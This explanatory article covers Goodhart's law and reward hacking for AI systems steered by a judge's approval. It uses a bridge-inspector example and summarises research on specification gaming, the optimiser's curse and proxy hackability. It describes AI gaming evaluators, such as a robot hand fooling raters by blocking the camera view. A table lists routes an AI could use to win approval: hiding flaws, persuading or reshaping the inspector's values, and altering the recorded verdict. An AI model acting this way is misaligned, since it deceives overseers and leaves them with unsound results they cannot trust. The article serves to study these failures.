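# Goodhart's law when an AI is told to win a judge's approval

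## The instruction, the judge and the intended goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. The law applies to AI systems whenever people steer them by an assessment of their output. Suppose a town wants a bridge that stands, but its engineer cannot write down everything that makes a bridge stand. She instead tells an AI system to produce a bridge design that the inspector approves. This seems reasonable, because a competent inspector mostly approves sound designs. But the AI could follow the instruction exactly by producing a design that passes inspection, even though the bridge built from it would collapse within a few years.

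The *intended goal* is what the engineer wants to be true of the design. The inspector is the *judge*, and his assessment, whether a yes or no or a mark out of 100, is the *verdict*. A judge can also be a trained model or an automatic scorer. In each case the verdict is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* lists some ordinary reasons why the two differ: people have to choose a proxy with limited time and resources, and a proxy cannot include long-term outcomes that nobody knows yet. For example, the town has to decide whether to build the bridge before anyone can know whether it will stand for fifty years.

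### From the design to the recorded signal

Several steps lie between a design and the score that reaches the AI, and something can go wrong at each of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the product | the design |
| V(x) | its true value, by the intended goal | how well a bridge built to the design stands |
| E(x) | the evidence that the judge sees | the drawings, calculations and ground reports on the inspector's desk |
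| J(x) | the judge's verdict | the inspector's approval, rejection or mark |
| R(x) | the recorded signal that serves as the AI's score | the entry in the approvals database |

V(x), the true value of a design, depends partly on facts about the site that aren't in the drawings. A design that would stand for a century on rock can sink into silt.

Those facts may not appear in E(x) either. For example, the ground reports might all come from boreholes on the east bank, while the west bank is silt. The inspector could not then find the problem in the documents on his desk, however carefully he read them.

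A judge can have complete evidence and still get it wrong, for example when the flaw is on page 340 of the calculations and he has one afternoon to read them. Judges of AI systems often have much less time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They spent three to five seconds on the average pair. The researchers allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random.

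Finally, R(x) can differ from J(x), as when the inspector rejects the design but a clerk enters an approval. An AI with access to the database could make the same entry, which would be *tampering*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, that every task specification exists physically, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. An agent that acts in the real world could in principle alter either one.

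Writing the verdict as J(x) implicitly assumes that it depends only on the design, x. A real inspector's verdict also depends on what people have told him and what he stands to gain. An AI that can affect those things can influence the judge without changing x.

A gap between value and verdict does not always do harm. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, define the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, or V(x) − J(x) in the symbols above. But they speak of a misspecified reward only where the proxy fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. An inspector who marks every design ten points too high still puts the best one first. (If he has to say yes or no against a fixed pass mark, the ten points matter a good deal, since they let unsafe bridges through.)

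### A verdict as evidence and a verdict as a target

In an invented example, human engineers submit 1,000 ordinary designs, 950 of them sound, to an inspector with a good record. The inspector passes all the sound designs and rejects 45 of the 50 unsound ones, so 955 pass. Anyone who uses a pass as evidence about a design from this group can be 99.5 per cent sure that the design is sound.

Now suppose that a process produces only unsound drafts and submits them one after another until one passes. Each draft has a one in ten chance of getting past the inspector. If his misses are independent, 22 drafts give a 90 per cent chance that at least one gets through. He is as careful as before, but every design he approves is unsound. The 99.5 per cent figure described how he did on a particular pile of designs, and it didn't predict how he would do on a different one.

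The example keeps his error rate at one in ten, but the rate could be higher, because designs made to pass may have their flaws in just the places where he does not look. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe this kind of failure in general terms. Their regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps every state of the world in which M clears some threshold. A high threshold can select states unlike any in which the regulator observed M and G together. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so measured wind speed predicts damage well enough on ordinary days but badly in a storm. A rule fitted to ordinary cases can fail in the same way when a factor too small to notice in those cases becomes large outside their range.

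Wang and colleagues describe much the same pattern in language models during training. Early on, high scores correlate with real quality. Stronger optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. A more capable optimiser can make this worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way round a slightly wrong specification that a poorer one would have missed. Even a judge without systematic bias will tend to overrate whichever output scores highest in a search, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

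### The origin of the law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. He was discussing British monetary policy. Economists had estimated how much money people would hold under given conditions, and central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money based on these estimates. By 1975 many of the estimated relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures of money that countries had chosen as targets. In his original formulation, as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart later called it "a throwaway line in a speech"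 in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The version most people now know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her example was exam results, which distinguish less between candidates the more an institution expects good results. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put it in similar words the year before.

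The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a parallel law in the 1970s, and arguably had the idea before Goodhart. Under Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark concerned a statistical relationship breaking down, while Campbell was thinking of people with something to gain. In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, schools paid outside contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. An AI told to design a bridge that the inspector approves could likewise argue that the inspector's approval was its goal.

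None of these statements is a theorem. Manheim and Garrabrant say that later writers have used the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous. The several mechanisms that share the name need separate treatment.

### How developers and users aim AI at verdicts

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (a program that chooses actions) tries things out, a reward function gives each result a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the developers can write the reward as a formula, the formula is the judge, and it scores only what they wrote into it. Krakovna and colleagues retell a case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In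 the boat-racing video game Coast Runners, developers gave an agent some reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

This behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected about 60 such cases by 2020, call it specification gaming and define it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They blame the task specification, since the learning algorithm did what it was designed to do. Wang and colleagues count something as reward hacking only if the optimisation makes the true objective worse. The broader definition is the useful one for the town. Suppose the judge rejects the AI's first nine designs and approves the tenth, which is no better. The narrower definition excludes this case because nothing has got worse,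 but the town still has no bridge that stands.

For many tasks nobody can write an adequate formula. A backflip is simple to recognise and hard to specify, as the AI company OpenAI observed in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its account of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Their method was an early form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It runs as a loop:

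1. The agent acts, and the software picks out pairs of short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those answers.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's recorded choices between clips as closely as possible.

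On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought agents close to the results of training on the true reward. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, and it looked better than one produced with a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing. But the agent practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours, and no person was watching for nearly all of that time. The agent's judge during training was the reward model, and J(x) was a prediction of what a person would have preferred. Errors could therefore arise when the raters misjudged the behaviour or when the reward model mispredicted the raters. Christiano and colleagues reduced the second kind of error by collecting comparisons throughout training, which kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

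A simulated robot hand showed the first kind. The hand was supposed to grasp an object while a rater watched from one angle. Instead, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The failure lay between V(x) and E(x), because the rater could judge the picture correctly and still be wrong about the hand. Nobody had altered the recorded answers. Wang and colleagues class both camera-angle tricks and the rewriting of tests as exploitation of the environment, but the two need different fixes, since better depth cues don't protect a test file.

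OpenAI gave no count of how often the hand did this, so the case shows only that it can happen. The method does not require any plan to deceive, so Krakovna and colleagues' statement that the agent learned to fool the evaluator can suggest too much intention. Training made a position that looked like a grasp more frequent because it received a higher predicted reward.

Developers now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way. Raters compare pairs of written answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and developers train the language model to raise its score from the reward model. In the standard version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, training maximises the average reward-model score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the kind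 of answer it gave before to get a high score.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have partly replaced them with *LLM judges*, large language models that score another model's outputs. The training target is then the judge's approximation of human values, which omits whatever the judge tends to overlook. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks, such as a test that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. These checks are objective but narrow. A checker that examines only the final answer gives a valid derivation the same score as a correct guess with invented working. In the town's case, such a checker would compare the stated load figures with the building code but could not detect whether anyone had calculated them.

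The engineer's instruction does not train the agent. She asks a finished agent, perhaps a language model that can run programs and send messages, for a design that the inspector will approve. When a system is trained on verdicts, they determine which behaviour becomes more frequent, and the system need not represent a judge at all. The robot hand could come to satisfy its raters without any information about them. The engineer's agent has the inspector named in its task, so it can work out what he checks and what he skips, even if no inspector's verdict played a part in its training. The two can also occur together, as when a user asks for an approved design from a model that its developer trained by RLHF. A model with that same training may instead receive an instruction that never mentions approval, such as a request for a bridge that stands. Whether it would still pursue approval depends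 on whether training on verdicts gives a system the goal of winning approval, and the robot hand's behaviour cannot settle that.

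## Choosing what a fixed judge rates highest

Suppose the inspector gives a design the same mark no matter who submits it, what they tell him or how often they try. The only way to get a higher mark is then to submit a different design. His mark J(x) can still differ from the true value V(x), because a search for the highest mark tends to pick designs that he overrates.

### The four variants of the law

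In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that the name "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined each one and gave a simple model of it.

| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy | The design with the highest mark is partly good and partly lucky |
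| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy occur in unusual cases, where its ordinary relationship to the goal fails | The inspector favours thick decks, and the thickest deck of all overloads its own piers |
| Causal | Someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks its link to the goal | Careful engineers draw neatly, so the inspector trusts neat drawings, and the AI tidies the drawings of a weak bridge |
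| Adversarial | Another agent, with a different goal, exploits the choice of proxy | A steel merchant supplies designs that score well and use far more steel than the bridge needs |

The causal variant can arise even when nobody is wrong about the facts. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. An intervention can also act at different points. A teacher who alters the marks changes only the proxy, while one who drills general test technique changes a shared cause of pupils' scores on two tests, and the scores then predict each other less well.

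An adversary uses the other three mechanisms for their own gain. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the "regressional" one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since a proxy can overstate the goal and still be the best available guide to it.

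The causal and adversarial variants have the most room to occur when an AI can influence the people and records around a judge. Regressional and extremal errors require only a choice among designs, so they arise even when nobody can influence the inspector.

### A fair judge and a lucky winner

In the simplest case, the designs' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inspector's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values, and his mark is J = V + error, where V is the design's true value. Garrabrant used this set-up in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of his list.

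The inspector's error averages zero over all designs. But if he marks 100 designs and the town takes the one with the highest mark, the winner's expected mark is about 3.55 and its expected value only about 1.77. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, and the marks have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest mark averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the marks, so on average half of any mark is value and half is error. With 10,000 designs, the expected mark rises to 5.45 and the expected value to 2.72.

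This overrating of the winner is called the optimiser's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a simpler example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the idea. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors then determine which option is picked less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected figures in *The Optimizer's Curse* that were wrong because of a simulation error, and the corrected figures showed the same pattern.

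In the bridge example, the curse makes the town expect too much from the winning design, but it doesn't change which design the town should choose. An engineer who knows the set-up can halve every mark to get a fair estimate of value. Halving leaves the order unchanged, so the design with the highest mark still has the highest expected value. The town does lose some value through the inspector's errors, since someone who could see V directly would find a design worth 3.85 among the 10,000. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classes regressional and extremal failures together as over-optimisation mistakes that people ought to be able to avoid, although it too accepts that the regressional effect is unavoidable in unconstrained optimisation.

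Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Across all designs, the correlation between mark and value is 0.71. Among designs that score above some high mark m, their formula gives a correlation of roughly 1.41/m, which is only 0.14 when m is 10. The mark is therefore a poor guide to which of the highest-marked designs is better. But the average value of designs scoring above m still rises by about half a point for each point added to m.

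The average value also rises with the mark when the error depends on the value, provided that the two are jointly normal and values vary more than errors do. More generally, if mark and value are jointly normal and positively correlated across ordinary designs, the average value rises with the mark at every level, so extra searching cannot make the winner worse on average.

### Rare designs that fool the inspector

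In a second version of the example, one draft in 10,000 is a trick design, which the inspector rates at 10 although its true value is −5. The rest are ordinary designs, as before. An ordinary design practically never scores 10, so a trick design wins whenever the search finds one.

In a search of 1,000 drafts, the chance of at least one trick design is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5 per cent. The winner's expected value is therefore 0.905 × 2.29 − 0.095 × 5, or about 1.6. The same calculation gives the other rows.

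| Designs searched | Chance of a trick design | Winner's expected J | Winner's expected V | Expected V if no trick designs existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.8 with roughly 300 designs and drops below zero a little after 4,000, while the expected mark keeps rising as more designs are searched. For the largest search, the expected value of −2.2 is an average of two very different outcomes. The town has a 37 per cent chance of a bridge worth about 2.7, better than any it could expect from a smaller search, and a 63 per cent chance of a bridge worth −5.

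Checking the inspector on ordinary designs would hardly reveal the problem. The trick designs lower the overall correlation between mark and value only from 0.707 to 0.701. If the town tested 1,000 random drafts to destruction, it would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no trick designs. A mark of 10 is at least suspicious in this example, but an inspector who only answers yes or no would give no such warning.

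Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant, which they call extremal, into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the judge's rule is too simple, as when an inspector treats extra deck thickness as extra strength and ignores the added weight. In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the judge's score and the goal changes beyond some boundary, as with the trick designs. Garrabrant's early post gives a simple example in which the proxy runs from 0 to 1,000 and equals the goal except at 1,000, where the goal is 0. The proxy and the goal are almost perfectly correlated, but choosing the highest proxy value gives the worst possible result.

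### Goodhart's Curse, premise by premise

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and named the result Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. People have true values V that they cannot write down, so they give a powerful AI a proxy U.
2. U differs from V in places, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. It may still be right on average.
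3. The AI searches a very large space of options for a high U.
4. A high U can come from a high V or from an upward error, so the search finds errors as well as good options. It leans towards options whose estimates are very uncertain, because the largest upward errors occur there.
5. A more powerful AI searches more options and finds errors that a weaker one would miss.

The AI will therefore tend to choose options where U overstates V, even though it is indifferent to V and isn't trying to cheat anyone.

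These premises are hard to dispute, but they establish less than the name suggests. The inspector with normally distributed errors fits the general pattern, yet more searching still gave the town better bridges. The conclusion that heavy optimisation makes things worse requires a further premise about how low V is where U is highest. The Arbital entry credits Garrabrant with the observation about normal distributions and acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

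Choosing the option with the highest estimate can favour bad options when some estimates are much noisier than others. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are each worth −$20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the chance that one of the bad actions gets the highest estimate is about 90 per cent. A decision-maker who knew the spread of each estimate and what such actions are usually worth would discount the noisier estimates, and Smith and Winkler recommended a correction of this kind. Yudkowsky replies that the correction depends on its own inputs, and that a wide enough search will find options where those inputs are wrong.

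He gives a similar reply to a more ambitious proposal, that the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people want. Its designers must then formally define the target it is estimating, T. As the AI learns more, U approaches T and the errors caused by ignorance disappear, but any gap between T and V remains. Suppose the designers defined T by reference to human brains. A young AI might avoid drastic acts because it knew it was unsure about brains. A more advanced one might learn everything about them and conclude that T is highest when everyone is on heroin. With no uncertainty about T left to make it cautious, it might no longer treat people's protests as evidence. The example is extreme, but the same problem applies to an AI that defers to the inspector only while it is unsure what he would say.

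### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A natural response is to look for a proxy that is safe however hard anyone optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when one exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define safety in terms of a *policy*, a rule for what an agent does in each situation, which may include acting at random. A proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this as a definition of hackability. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

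The result is almost wholly negative. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so that it gives every policy the same score. (The definition also lets through a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, but then nothing has gone wrong to begin with.)

A small invented case shows why the condition is so hard to meet. Suppose the AI can produce three designs:

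| Design | Inspector's mark | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The inspector ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that tosses a coin between A and C has an expected mark of 5 and an expected value of 5, while a policy that always produces B has a mark of 9 and a value of 1. Switching from the coin toss to B raises the mark and lowers the value, so the mark is hackable. Ranking single outcomes correctly doesn't prevent this, because policies can mix outcomes, and a mixture's expected mark depends on the sizes of the gaps between marks as well as their order.

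The same case shows that hackability may mean little in practice. An AI that maximises the mark will produce C, which is also the best design. The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists somewhere among all possible policies, but not that an optimiser will make it. Skalse and colleagues describe unhackability as a very strong condition. *Repairing Reward Functions* applies the definition to just two policies, the best policy for its repaired reward and a reference policy. Unhackability is attainable there because only one comparison has to come out right, instead of infinitely many.

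### The geometry of overoptimisation

What an optimiser will do depends on the path it takes. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that path in *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy can be summarised as a list of numbers recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state.

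Because of this, a reward function acts like a direction in space. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and optimising a reward means moving as far as possible through the solid in that reward's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a step from inside the solid in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face. The agent can still raise the proxy by sliding along the face, but this changes its direction, and the true reward may fall.

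Two dimensions are enough to show this. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gives numbers that fit the bridge example. Let x be the effort put into the deck and y the effort put into the foundations. The bridge's true value is x + 2y. The inspector looks only at the deck, so his mark is x. The budget limits x + y to 20.

| Stage | Deck (x), which is also the mark | Foundations (y) | True value |
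|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| Budget runs out | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Highest possible mark | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Until the budget runs out, the designer can improve the deck without spending less on the foundations. After that, the designer can raise the mark only by spending less on the foundations, and the bridge with the highest mark is worse than the one the designer started with.

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random processes and branching trees. In each they drew a true reward and another reward at random, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They describe the effect as common but not universal. The percentage depends heavily on how they sampled, since proxies closer in direction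 to the true reward caused fewer drops, and nobody knows how close a real judge's verdict would come. (Other researchers had already measured similar curves in language models.)

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. At each stage, she calculates how much the proxy rises per unit of distance moved. While that rate is high, the path runs nearly straight towards the proxy, so every reward within the angle must also be rising. She stops when the rate falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward, because from then on at least one reward she cannot rule out would fall.

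In the bridge example, the mark at first gains 1 for each unit of distance. Once the budget runs out, the path turns by 45 degrees and the gain drops to 0.71. The true direction is about 63 degrees from the mark's direction. Since 0.71 is less than sin 63°, which is 0.89, the rule stops the search exactly where the value peaks, at 30. But a designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 30 degrees would compare 0.71 with sin 30°, which is 0.5, and continue the search until the foundations were gone.

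With a correct angle, early stopping prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even though most of the others would still be rising, so it often stops while the true reward could still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. That might be true of a bridge, but the town would need a sound figure for θ. The researchers suggest that an expensive check on the true reward, such as expert judgement, could provide an estimate.

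### Whether heavy optimisation normally ends badly

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can determine in advance when to stop optimising a general-purpose AI safely. They argue that a trained system is certain to depart from what its developer wanted, because the stated objective differs from the intent, the training data are finite, the model can represent only some solutions, and the training algorithm doesn't find the best of those. They then rely on mathematical results such as those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, who showed that the outcome depends critically on how common very large discrepancies are. In a general-purpose system, the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves out. Maier and colleagues conclude that the "strong" form of the law, in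 which further optimisation does active harm, is a "plausible default", and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The first step is sound, but not every discrepancy ruins the result. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions. They also hold that nobody can measure the relevant distribution, because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a good reason to say that harm cannot be ruled out, but a weaker reason to call it the default, since the same ignorance counts against any confident view of the distribution. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, very large errors that are independent of the goal make further optimisation useless, while the harmful outcome appears in an example where large errors go with low value. The outcome therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as on their size. Karwowski and colleagues'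 experiments in small environments do not support a general default of harm either, since the true reward fell in only about a fifth of them.

Armstrong writes the true value V as the proxy J plus an unknown difference W, and assumes that every possible W is exactly as likely as −W. The differences then cancel on average, so the expected value of any plan is its proxy score. An agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect should therefore still maximise the proxy.

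He then argues that the symmetry rarely holds for things people care about. If a factory wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal, an agent that maximises the count will make a lot of metal pieces and few nails. In the mirror-image case, the factory owner's true goal is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Maximising the count would serve that owner very well, but no such owner exists. Someone who expects maximising the proxy to be worse than some default plan has therefore ruled out many of the possible differences between the proxy and the true goal, and an agent with the same information should no longer simply maximise the proxy. A commenter objected that, without more knowledge of W, the agent would just find another plan with an enormous proxy score that the new information doesn't count against. Someone replying in the thread conceded that one bit of information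 can't help much.

"Symmetric errors" can also mean two things. Armstrong's errors are symmetric around the mark, so if the mark is 8, the true value is as likely to be 10 as 6. That mark is the best estimate of value, and choosing the highest mark is best. In Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions, the estimates are symmetric around each true value. This is a much weaker guarantee, and the highest estimate usually belongs to a bad action. A judge who is right on average across all designs may satisfy neither condition at the top of the range, as with the trick designs, where every one with a mark of 10 was worth −5.

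Both positions therefore depend on what the proxy leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth states conditions for harm in a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. The world has several features, such as the effort put into the deck and into the foundations. Each feature has a lowest possible level, resources are limited, and the proxy rises with some features but omits the others. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. An agent that keeps an omitted feature above its minimum has not maximised the proxy, because it could reduce that feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes, and score higher.

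This result sounds alarming, but whether it is bad depends on how much the unmentioned features matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a technical condition, compactness, which guarantees that proxy optimisation becomes as costly as one likes if an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. He also objects that the condition excludes any true utility with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in such cases too. He proposes two replacements:

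- *Minimal Balance*: every attainable state that is best by the true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, but it may still improve on the present.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

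The bridge that started with a value of 22 meets both conditions. Without foundations, no bridge within the budget can be worth more than 20. If the designer had started with only 4 units of effort in the foundations and 2 in the deck, the initial value would have been 10, and even the highest-marked bridge would have been an improvement. Actual Balance would then fail, but Minimal Balance would still hold. A required minimum for the foundations can also make the highest-marked bridge an improvement. If the building code required at least 5 units there, regardless of what the inspector thought of them, the highest-marked bridge would have 15 units in the deck and 5 in the foundations, and its value would be 25, more than the original 22.

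Neth thinks Actual Balance is often plausible, because things that nobody measures usually have some weight in the current world. This partly supports Maier and colleagues in cases where an AI controls most of the resources and its objective omits something important. But harm isn't the general rule, because it depends on whether the omitted feature competes with the features that raise the score, and on how far that omitted feature can fall. Harm can also occur without Neth's conditions, since the trick designs caused it without any trade-off over a budget.

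His results also cover only where optimisation ends, not how long the decline takes to begin. In practice he favours optimising until the true utility starts to fall and then stopping, which requires less information than using the angle between rewards. But somebody still has to notice the fall, and Neth points out that the effects may be delayed. The town might not learn that it had pressed too hard for the inspector's approval until years after the bridge opened.

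## Influencing the judge

If the AI can influence the inspector, it can get a higher mark without changing the design. His verdict becomes J(x, s), where x is the design and s is his state: what he has seen, what he believes, what he wants from a bridge and what he stands to gain or lose.

### Routes to approval

An AI with an unsound design has at least five ways to win approval for it.

| Route | In the bridge example | Link it acts on |
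|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw | The AI leaves the west-bank boreholes out of the file | From the true value V to the evidence E |
| Persuade the inspector | It argues that silt at that depth is harmless | From E to the verdict J, through his beliefs |
| Change what he wants | It brings him to care more about cost than about long life | From E to J, through his standards |
| Choose a lenient inspector | It submits the design to the district with the easiest inspector | Which J applies |
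| Alter the recorded verdict | It changes "rejected" to "approved" in the database | From J to the recorded signal R |

Each route gets past a different safeguard. A complete file exposes a hidden flaw but doesn't help once the AI has convinced the inspector that silt doesn't matter. Choosing a lenient inspector changes nobody's mind, since every inspector still marks honestly. Only altering the record bypasses the inspector's judgement completely, which makes it tampering. With a bribe or a threat, the inspector sees the flaw, understands it and signs anyway.

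*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) applies the usual distinctions between persuasion, deception and coercion to cases where the judge may itself be an AI. In persuasion, the target accepts information or arguments and comes to prefer the requested action. Deception takes different skills, because the deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. Coercion relies on threats. An AI judge may not be able to suffer, but it may depend on certain tools or need to complete a task, and another agent can threaten to interfere with either.

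If the AI changes what the inspector wants, someone has to decide which of his standards to use, a problem the other routes don't raise. Suppose he values durability and gives a cheap bridge design 3 out of 10. After months of the AI's memos about maintenance budgets, he values low cost and gives the same design 9. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of step-by-step choice to let the AI's actions change the person's reward function, so the same step can score differently before and after the change. It compares eight natural ways to define alignment in this setting, all of which may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or require impractical caution. For instance, always using the inspector's original standards would stop the AI from gaining by changing them, but it would also ignore anything he had since learned about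 bridges.

### A test for the incentive to influence

Whether an AI stands to gain by influencing the inspector depends partly on how its score is set up. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for its score and a third for everything else that matters, and an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The bridge example has two chains of arrows:

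- AI's action → design → evidence → verdict → score
- AI's action → inspector's state → verdict → score

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score. The inspector's state meets this condition, because the AI can affect it and it affects the score. The AI also has an incentive to control the design, as the town hoped.

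The formal definition compares two expected scores. Suppose the AI's best policy includes a misleading memo and has a 0.95 chance of winning approval. The second score is the chance of approval if the inspector were in the state he would have been in without the memo, with everything else about the policy unchanged. If that chance is 0.80, the AI was gaining by influencing his state. It has an *instrumental control incentive* on that state if such a difference exists under every best policy.

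Everitt and colleagues prove that if a diagram has no such chain, no system with that diagram can have the incentive. If there is a chain, some system with that diagram has the incentive, though a particular one may not. For example, if the inspector ignores memos, the AI has nothing to gain from them, even though the arrow is there. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so the town can't use it to tell whether the AI would gain more by improving the design or by influencing the inspector. An AI without the incentive could still change the inspector's mind as a side effect.

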